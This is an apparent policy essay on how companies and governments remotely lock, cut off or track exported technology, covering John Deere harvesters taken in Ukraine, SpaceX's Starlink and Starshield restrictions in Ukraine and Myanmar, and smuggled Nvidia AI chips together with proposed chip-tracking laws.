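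Detectors also cannot stop machines whose manufacturers do not fit them. ROTOBO's *対ロシア経済制裁に対応した工作機械産業、レアアース産業の動き* (2026), a Japanese study of trade statistics, found that Russia's machine-tool market had shifted from dependence on the West to dependence on China. Research by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*, attributes 80 to 90 percent of Russia's machine-tool imports in 2023 and 2024 to China, though some of those machines carried non-Chinese brands. StateWatch maintains that Chinese lathes are not good enough for the most precise work. If so, locks on Japanese machines could still affect the missile and aircraft plants that most want those machines.

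### The harvesters that would not start

A theft in Ukraine shows how much easier it is to lock a machine when its owner wants it locked. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. They moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. Later accounts generally attribute the lock to John Deere.

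Harvesters are not normally subject to dual-use controls, but they can be easier to reach remotely than the Tsugami lathes. Modern John Deere machines can report their position and receive commands over a mobile phone network, so the dealer could follow the harvesters on their journey. A lathe on a factory floor may have no outside connection, or its owner may unplug it.

The dealer also knew at once which machines were missing and had a strong reason to help. The Russian factories, by contrast, had paid for their lathes and wanted to keep them running, and the Chinese companies that supplied them had no reason to report where the lathes had gone. METI needed a warning from Ukraine and an investigation to trace even 30 machines.

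Locking the harvesters did not get them back. CNN's source said they were at a farm near Grozny, and that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. Even if that failed, the source said, the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

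## Cutting off Starlink terminals in Ukraine and Myanmar

A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX, unlike a stolen harvester, which can run without John Deere once someone gets past its lock. The terminal is a flat dish, small enough to fit on a drone, that connects to the internet through SpaceX's satellites in low orbit, so the company can cut off service remotely. It has done this to criminal compounds in Myanmar and Russian troops in Ukraine. In October 2026 Ukraine's own forces lost part of their service. American officials suggested that SpaceX was responsible, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested that the US government was.

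### Three ways to refuse a terminal

Each Starlink terminal has identifying numbers and belongs to a customer account. The network needs the terminal's location to point a satellite beam at it. A communications specialist quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* said that SpaceX knows exactly where its terminals are and could easily shut down Russian accounts. An AI chip, by contrast, can keep calculating with no outside connection.

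SpaceX can use this information to block an area, to block particular terminals, or to admit only terminals on an approved list. If Russian and Ukrainian units a few kilometres apart both use Starlink, blocking the area would cut off both. The Washington Times (2026) explained that a blanket blackout was impossible in Ukraine for this reason. Blocking particular terminals spares the Ukrainians, but somebody has to identify each Russian dish, and the Russians can replace a blocked dish with another one bought abroad.

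An approved list makes new Russian terminals useless unless someone registers them, but it also cuts off legitimate users who don't register in time. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals in early 2026, according to The Insider's *No connection*, so if 1 percent had not been registered by the deadline, about 2,000 would have stopped working.

SpaceX can also refuse service to a terminal that is moving too fast. This affects drones but not a dish in a trench or on a clinic roof.

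### The coverage limits of 2022

SpaceX turned on Starlink in Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022, at the request of Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs. The company chose where the service would work. The Insider, citing Reuters, says Musk ordered a shutdown that autumn during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, fearing that Russia might respond to a Ukrainian success with nuclear weapons. Reuters reported that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

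The Insider also says that Musk turned the service off for Ukrainian naval drones approaching Russia's fleet near Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, originally wrote the same but later corrected his account to say that Starlink had never worked off the Crimean coast and that Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk has also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. If the corrected account is right, SpaceX declined to extend its service near Crimea, whereas in Kherson it reportedly cut off units already relying on it. No regulator is known to have ordered either decision.

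The US government later became a paying customer, which gave it more influence. In August 2025 the State Department approved a possible $150 million sale to extend service for Ukraine's terminals, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine also began to treat Washington as having a say in where Starlink worked. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence on Russian territory.

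### How Russian forces got Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how middlemen bought terminals in third countries and activated them in other people's names. The terminals did not work inside Russia but started working as they approached the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). SpaceX's area block was working as intended, but it could not stop this kind of diversion because the Russian units were using the terminals inside the area where Starlink was supposed to work.

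Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). In 2024 a Pentagon official said the United States was working with Ukraine and SpaceX to stop them, but by 2025 the practice was widespread. Soldiers used it to send their commanders live video from reconnaissance drones and to correct artillery fire.

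At the end of 2025, Russian forces began putting Starlink terminals on attack drones in large numbers. These drones are hard to jam, and their operators can steer them in real time from far away. On 26 January 2026, one circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

### The registration scheme

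By 31 January, Starlink terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal when moving faster than 90 km/h. On 2 February Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that unregistered terminals would stop working altogether. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the cabinet had passed a resolution creating a list of registered terminals, and the ministry was carrying it out with SpaceX. Ukraine decides which terminals go on the list, and SpaceX allows or blocks terminals on its network.

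Censor.NET's *Starlink registration* lists the identifying numbers that owners submit for each terminal. One is on the box, and others are in the Starlink app. Military units apply through DELTA, their battlefield software, and businesses through a government website. Civilians have to go to a service centre in person because, for security reasons, the ministry did not want them to register online.

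The first list included terminals submitted by midnight on 3 February. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), ten days after the drone circled over Kyiv.

### What Russian units lost

Russian military bloggers complained immediately. One wrote that control of the troops had gone back to what it was in 2022, and another that most command posts had no video. Russia's deputy defence minister said the shutdown had not affected drone operations. The bloggers are probably more believable, since they support the war and had little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success.

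The battlefield numbers are harder to interpret because the fall in clashes began three days before SpaceX cut off the terminals and followed an unusually busy day. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The average for January and February was about 180 a day.

Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. The Insider gave a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres. NATO officials linked the advance directly to the shutdown, although Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area. OSW described Russian gains on other parts of the front in the days after the cut-off.

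The clearest effect was on long-range drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes far behind Ukrainian lines, posted none in the first weeks after the shutdown. Russian ground units went back to radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable. Some bought dishes for a Russian satellite service, but soldiers complained that these were slow, expensive and hard to align. The size of the dishes also helped Ukrainian forces find command posts. By Ukrainian estimates, the Russians would need up to six months to rebuild their communications. Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", which seems a fair judgement.

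### Ukrainians who lost their connection

The scheme also cut off some of the Ukrainian units it was meant to protect, because nobody had registered their terminals in time, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Many soldiers were using terminals that they or volunteers had bought, so their commanders may not have had a complete list of them.

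The answers to common questions in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* show what could go wrong with registration. It took up to 48 hours, because SpaceX received an updated list only once a day. Russian strikes had damaged the power supply, so queues formed at service centres early in the morning. The online service for businesses was not ready when the blocking began. An owner whose terminal stayed offline could not check whether it was on the list. When people asked how to appeal, the ministry replied that this was a security matter and that it would give details later.

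Ukraine could at least undo these mistakes, because a blocked terminal works again once it is on the list. A family that missed the deadline kept its dish and lost its connection for only a few days, though a unit under attack might not be able to wait that long. Running the old and new systems side by side for longer would have cut off fewer Ukrainians, but it would also have let Russian drones use Starlink for longer.

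### Buying a place on the list

Russian forces soon offered Ukrainians money to register the forces' terminals, and Ukrainian officials said that people in Russia were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering them. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. In response, Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals, along with almost $6,000 in fees from soldiers who used the services.

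On 25 July Ukraine's security service detained a man in Dnipro who had activated more than 1,000 terminals for Russia, according to РБК-Україна's *Активував росіянам понад 1000 Starlink. СБУ затримала агента РФ у Дніпрі* (2026). Алєксєєв's *СБУ викрила масштабну схему активації Starlink для росіян* (2026) reports that the service then blocked all of them. In Kyiv in October, the service detained another suspected agent, who had tried to activate 148 terminals, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент пытался активировать для РФ 148 систем «Старлинк»*.

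SpaceX could not have identified these terminals from its own records, because Ukraine had told the company they were legitimate. The scheme depends on checks at the service centres, much as an export licence depends on what officials know about the buyer. But once investigators had found the man in Dnipro, blocking his terminals was easy. Japan reportedly could not do the same with the Tsugami lathes it had traced to Russia.

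The scheme was still running at the end of November, when Ukraine began accepting another type of serial number to make registration easier, according to 24 Канал's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (2026).

### The speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection in flight. They were using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, although Ukrainian officials said both services were affected. *Ukraine's Starlink restrictions raise suspicions of Musk, Trump retaliation* (Ravid, 2026) cites officials who said terminals were disconnecting above 160 km/h and sometimes above 80 km/h. One army corps reported connection gaps of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.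 Units had received no warning and had to cancel missions.

Within two days the service was working at speeds of up to 160 km/h, still too slow for the interceptor drones that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that some of the most widely used Ukrainian drones could fly at only half their previous speed.

Musk wrote that "Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government" and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. White House officials told the Ukrainians that they did not control SpaceX. Then two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine had come from inside the White House, in a message to Defense Department leaders, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White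 House* (2026). The officials did not say who had made the decision. The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

A senior US official responded that the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other members of the administration. ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied any involvement by the administration. On 22 October Trump said the service was back at full speed and that "he put it back", apparently meaning Musk. A European official said the same day that nothing had changed.

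Full speed returned after about ten days, but the limit was back nearly three weeks later (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine’s Starshield links*, 2026). Reuters reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that the limit affected the whole front line (*Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but Zelensky did not believe this explanation. A fault is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence if one produced the same 100 mph limit twice.

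Investigators have made little progress. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether American officials had approved the limits or known about them in advance (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector*, 2026). The inspector general declined, according to *Pentagon watchdog refuses bipartisan Senate request to probe Ukraine Starlink outages* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). On 20 November, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that a leading Democrat in Congress was threatening to withhold money for SpaceX's systems until someone explained who had ordered the slowdown.

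### The scam compounds in Myanmar

Criminal groups run large compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand, where workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, run online scams that target people around the world. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several of these border areas. The operators turned to generators and Starlink, although SpaceX had no licence to operate in Myanmar. The news agency AFP found nearly 80 dishes on a single roof at KK Park, one of the best-known compounds.

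Thai politicians and a former American prosecutor had urged SpaceX to act. In the summer of 2025 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Musk about the terminals, and the committee began an investigation. Congress could demand documents and testimony, but Hassan's letter did not oblige SpaceX to disconnect anyone.

Myanmar's army announced on 20 October that it had raided KK Park and seized 30 Starlink terminals. Two days later Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, said the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. Dreyer presented this as enforcement of the company's rules and the law, and did not mention a government order.

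More than 1,500 people fled from KK Park to Thailand in the following days. The army's raid and SpaceX's announcement came so close together that it is hard to say how much the loss of internet contributed to their flight. Compounds could also move or find another connection.

SpaceX did not explain how it had chosen the terminals. Dreyer's description, "in the vicinity", suggests that location played a large part, which would make the cutoff closer to an area block than to a block on known offenders. Clinics, journalists and armed opponents of the military government in Myanmar also rely on Starlink because the authorities often cut other connections. People living next to a compound could also have lost service, and Myanmar had no registration scheme through which they could get it back.

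American law enforcement became more directly involved in November 2025, when the Justice Department set up a task force on scam centres and obtained warrants covering Starlink terminals and accounts linked to compounds in Myanmar. A warrant requires evidence about particular terminals and a judge's approval, whereas SpaceX had disabled the earlier 2,500 terminals without either.

### Who had the authority

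Under international radio rules, each government decides who may transmit from its territory. Ukraine therefore had clear authority to require registration, including in the areas that Russia occupied. But it could not enforce the requirement there without SpaceX, which agreed to help when Ukraine asked. There is no public sign that Ukraine could have compelled the company to do so.

Myanmar's government also had the legal right to forbid the terminals, but it did not control much of the border region. The United States had authority over SpaceX, whose satellites it licenses. In May 2025 it imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, the militia that controls the area around KK Park. American companies are barred from providing services to sanctioned groups, so SpaceX may have had a legal reason to act as well as a public-relations one. Neither the Federal Communications Commission nor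 the Bureau of Industry and Security is known to have ordered any of these cut-offs.

Starshield is different because the US government is the customer. The senators understood that the Space Force administered the contracts for at least some of Ukraine's service. If the White House did order the speed limit, it was instructing a contractor, so it would not have needed the powers BIS uses against exporters. It also would not have had to publish a reason or give Ukraine a chance to object.

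### Whether one company should hold this power

The main argument for leaving the decision to SpaceX is that it can act faster than a government. Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*, a Ukrainian government account, says the defence ministry contacted the company within hours of the first reports and that the response was "immediate". After the machine-tool diversion in Nanchang, the Commerce Department took six weeks just to suspend the remaining licences. A government that had to issue an order, allow comments and defend the order in court might have taken months to stop the drones over Ukraine.

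SpaceX acted quickly only once Ukraine had decided what it wanted. By then, Russian troops had been using Starlink for two years, and SpaceX could not tell the Russians' terminals from Ukrainian ones without Ukraine's list. SpaceX could act quickly because it controlled the network. The October limit also took effect overnight, regardless of who ordered it, and a government that can give the operator instructions benefits equally from this speed.

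The objection to company control is that one person can change the course of a battle without giving reasons or answering to voters. The reports about Kherson are the main evidence for this. In October, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter that applies the same objection to Starshield. The letter argues that either "a private contractor independently made life-and-death national security decisions" or the president restricted an ally's communications, and that both possibilities are alarming.

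Musk has also argued that a commercial company should not support offensive military action, and has said that the government decides how Starshield works. Vice President JD Vance found it understandable that Musk did not want to be in the middle of a war without government direction. Musk was defending himself and Vance was defending an ally, but many of SpaceX's critics would agree with the principle.

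Government control would not have protected Ukraine in October if the officials who spoke to Reuters are right. The Ukrainian units had no notice, no stated reason and no one to appeal to. A contract could require a named official to sign any restriction and tell the user about it, with an exception for emergencies that expires after a day or two. This rule would have barely delayed the cut-off of Russian drones.

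Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk in October whether SpaceX was playing politics with its products. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, which no foreign company could switch off. Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*, reports that Ukraine has named 49 companies involved in the project, 23 of which none of Ukraine's allies have sanctioned.

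## AI chips already sold

SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal because the terminal has to contact the company's network, but an AI chip in a data centre can run without contacting anyone. US authorities therefore cannot switch off a chip that reaches a user barred by American law from having it. They can make it illegal to use or repair the chip, prosecute smugglers within their reach, and stop suppliers from selling the user more. There seems to be no publicly known case of a diverted AI chip being returned from China.

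Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) that come from the American company Nvidia. GPUs were first designed for video games, and AI companies use thousands of them together to train and run models. Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs, from oldest to newest, are the A100, the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

### Why a smuggled chip keeps working

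Data-centre operators typically buy Nvidia's chips in servers that hold eight each. To use the chips, an operator needs two pieces of software, which Nvidia offers as free downloads: a driver, which lets the server's main processor send work to the chips, and CUDA, a set of programming tools. If Nvidia blocked downloads in China, an operator in Shenzhen could still get both through a foreign internet connection or copy them from someone else's disk. Some of Nvidia's paid software checks for a licence, but operators can train models without it. They therefore don't need any regular permission from Nvidia that it could withhold to stop them using the chips.

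Some powerful American chips reached China legally. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to stay within American limits and sold them to Chinese customers without needing a licence. The United States began to require licences for the H800 in October 2023 and for the H20 in April 2025. General Prohibition Ten (GP10) does not cover chips that arrived lawfully before those requirements, so BIS has even less power over them than over smuggled chips.

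### How many chips have reached China

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had as much computing power as several hundred thousand H100s.

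Prices offer a rough check on these estimates. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and that a server with eight B200s sold there for about $490,000. At about $61,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips, or 65,000 over a year at the same rate. This is compatible with the larger estimates, because the newspaper could count only the sales it had evidence for and a B200 does the work of at least two H100s. The best available guess seems to be that the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, but the real number could be much lower or higher. The number that arrived in 2026 is even less certain.

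*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary on ChinaTechNews.com, recalls that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang pointed out that one Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, but that is the weight of a full rack, and a smuggler can ship single servers or take the chips out. On 3 December 2026, however, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

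### Seizures and prosecutions

American authorities have the most power over a chip while it is still in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, others in the wider scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and described the goods on shipping papers as ordinary electrical parts. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, about a twentieth of the value of the chips that the Financial Times estimated had reached China in a single quarter.

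In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China in two shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise computers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The indictment led to arrests, but only after the 400 A100s had been shipped.

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also accused the defendants of filling a warehouse with dummy servers to fool inspectors. If that is true, an officer on an end-use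 check could have counted the right number of machines and found nothing wrong.

Other governments can also prosecute. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether that was their final destination.

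These cases have kept some hardware out of China and may deter other smugglers, but none appears to have recovered a chip that had already arrived there. In 1997 China agreed to a US request to return one Sun server from a known institute. A similar request for AI chips would cover hundreds of thousands of small objects, mostly at unknown addresses. Their owners have often paid well above the American price and would struggle to replace them.

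### Conditions on approved buyers

BIS has more influence over foreign companies that buy chips with its permission and want to buy more of them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed AI companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

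Suppose one of these companies has received 20,000 chips when BIS finds that it has let a forbidden Chinese customer use them. Revoking the licence would block only the remaining 15,000, but the company will need newer chips within a few years and may drop the customer rather than risk losing access to them. G42 has responded to this kind of pressure before, agreeing to phase out its Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology.

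BIS also attaches conditions to some sales to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets Chinese companies apply for chips such as the H200, but limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. A laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the country, and the recipient must screen its customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS can enforce the volume limit and the testing within the United States, but to enforce the screening it needs to know what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

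### Withholding software and repairs

Nvidia says that it provides service and support only for authorised products, and that trying to build a data centre from smuggled ones is a "losing proposition". The company can refuse a warranty claim when it recognises the serial number of a missing chip, but stopping someone from downloading its free software under another name is much harder. BIS has argued that supplying software updates for Huawei's Ascend chips can count as servicing them. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a smuggled H100, although the driver its owner already has would keep working without updates.

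Chinese workshops have taken over some of the repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips. One said it handled up to 500 chips a month and had built a test room for 256 servers. A repair typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), much less than the price of a new chip.

Even without repairs, a large group of chips would wear out slowly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate there would be about 1,490 faults a year, or one for every eleven chips. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, which is too pessimistic, and nobody repaired any, about three-quarters would still work after three years. By then the owner might want to replace them anyway. Refusing support does less damage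 to a data centre than it did to S7's newest Airbuses, because a data centre can set aside a broken chip and keep using the rest.

### Data centres in third countries

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with a rule that applies partly to chips their owners already have. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

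"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an operator must add together the performance of data centres that work together as one system, so it cannot avoid the rule by putting 500 chips in each of three linked buildings.

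An operator that received its chips for a permitted purpose also needs a licence if it later starts renting that much computing to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so when BIS published the rule, on 19 November, have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which means they may not be able to buy more chips. BIS is not ordering them to return the chips they already have or turn them off.

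This threat should work well on an operator that plans to expand and has many other customers. It is weaker against a company that set up a data centre for one Chinese client and already has all the chips it needs. BIS is also pressuring host governments. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. It now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet the reporting requirements.

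Operators may challenge what the rule implies about earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements on their legal status "significant but contestable". Nvidia wants Congress to give the remote-access rules a basis in statute, which suggests that their present legal basis is not entirely secure. Honest buyers will also have more paperwork. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

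### The chips sold to Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to establish whether chips have been diverted. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped China evade the controls. Documents released since then describe contracts worth $13.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a contract can cover chips the supplier has not yet delivered.

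In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily. BIS can send a supplier an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer, but Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

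Stopping sales did nothing about the chips Megaspeed already had. In 2025 Nvidia said that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting them. In December 2026, Huang told the Senate committee in a written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent media reports had raised more questions and Nvidia was still investigating. In an interview with House committees two days earlier, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. Nvidia's sales records should show how many chips it sold to Megaspeed, but they cannot show where those chips are now.

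Senator Ruben Gallego also asked Jensen Huang about Megaspeed's ownership and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Huang said that ownership was not the reason and that, as far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. American rules already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted to install them. The legality of the sales could therefore depend on who controlled Megaspeed, even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia.

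In his written statement, Huang called for government and industry to work together because "no company alone can stop smuggling". He presented Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but did not propose switching off or retrieving any chips.

### What Fleet Intelligence can detect

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free, optional service. A program on the customer's servers sends information about the chips to Nvidia's service. The customer can see all its GPUs on a map, check whether they are working properly, and verify cryptographically that they are genuine and have not been tampered with. The system estimates a chip's location from server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

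Fleet Intelligence can only read data. Nvidia said at the launch that the program could not change how a GPU was set up or ran, and that Nvidia's GPUs contained no kill switch. If the program shows that a chip is in the wrong country, someone still has to go and find it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Other customers can apparently still decline. If a neocloud refuses, Nvidia's obvious penalty is to stop supplying it, as it did with Megaspeed. Nvidia will also continue visiting customers' sites itself, and has created the posts of chief compliance officer and head of a new national-security team.

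The requirement could help Nvidia notice if a neocloud in Malaysia bought 10,000 chips, installed 8,000 and sold the rest to a dealer who shipped them to China. Nvidia would see only 8,000 chips reporting and could ask about the others. The customer would have to explain whether they were broken, disconnected, still in their boxes or gone. Without the software, Nvidia might not find out until its staff visited and counted the chips. The customer could not use dummy servers to hide the missing chips, because the servers would fail the cryptographic check.

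The software is less useful against a buyer that does not expect to deal with Nvidia again. A shell company can take delivery, resell everything and close before anyone asks why no chips are reporting. Its customer in China has no reason to install the software. The software also would not reveal that a chip in the right building was being used by a forbidden client, unless the operator disclosed it.

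Fleet Intelligence's coverage is also still small. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wanted to go further than tracking. In early May 2025 he told Reuters about plans for a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules. One would require a way to check that chips were where their export licences allowed. The other would require a form of remote disablement, preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

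Senator Tom Cotton, and then Foster and other House members, introduced the Chip Security Act later that month. The bill kept location verification, which it would have required within 180 days. It would also have made licence holders tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. It did not require unlicensed chips to stop working.

By March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had loosened the bill. The text it approved, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips. The mechanism must, as far as is practicable, enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce decides whether to require a hardware feature, a software feature or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. A feature that stops a chip from starting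 in an unauthorized location might qualify, and so would an auditor's visit to check serial numbers.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the inspections don't have to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest this is a serious weakness. Commerce could fix it with stricter inspection rules.

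The March text would do very little about chips already sold. It applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which most naturally means shipments after Commerce's requirement takes effect. An H100 running in Kuala Lumpur since 2024 would not need a mechanism as long as it stayed with its owner. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the deadline, the sale would be an in-country transfer and the requirement could apply. The chip could then be inspected or checked with software, but nobody could add new circuits to it. A smuggled chip in China could change hands many times, and its sellers would presumably ignore the requirement each time.

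The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill that same month, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in a November interview that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposals in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

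Foster wants the bill to pass, so this is not neutral evidence. But Fleet Intelligence already does some of what the strictest version of the bill would require. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), that version would make GPUs signal their location when they come online. The association may have been more worried about reliability, cost and foreign customers' reactions than about whether engineers could build such a system.

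The Chip Security Act is now in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, according to the text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which covers future chip exports. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill would go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

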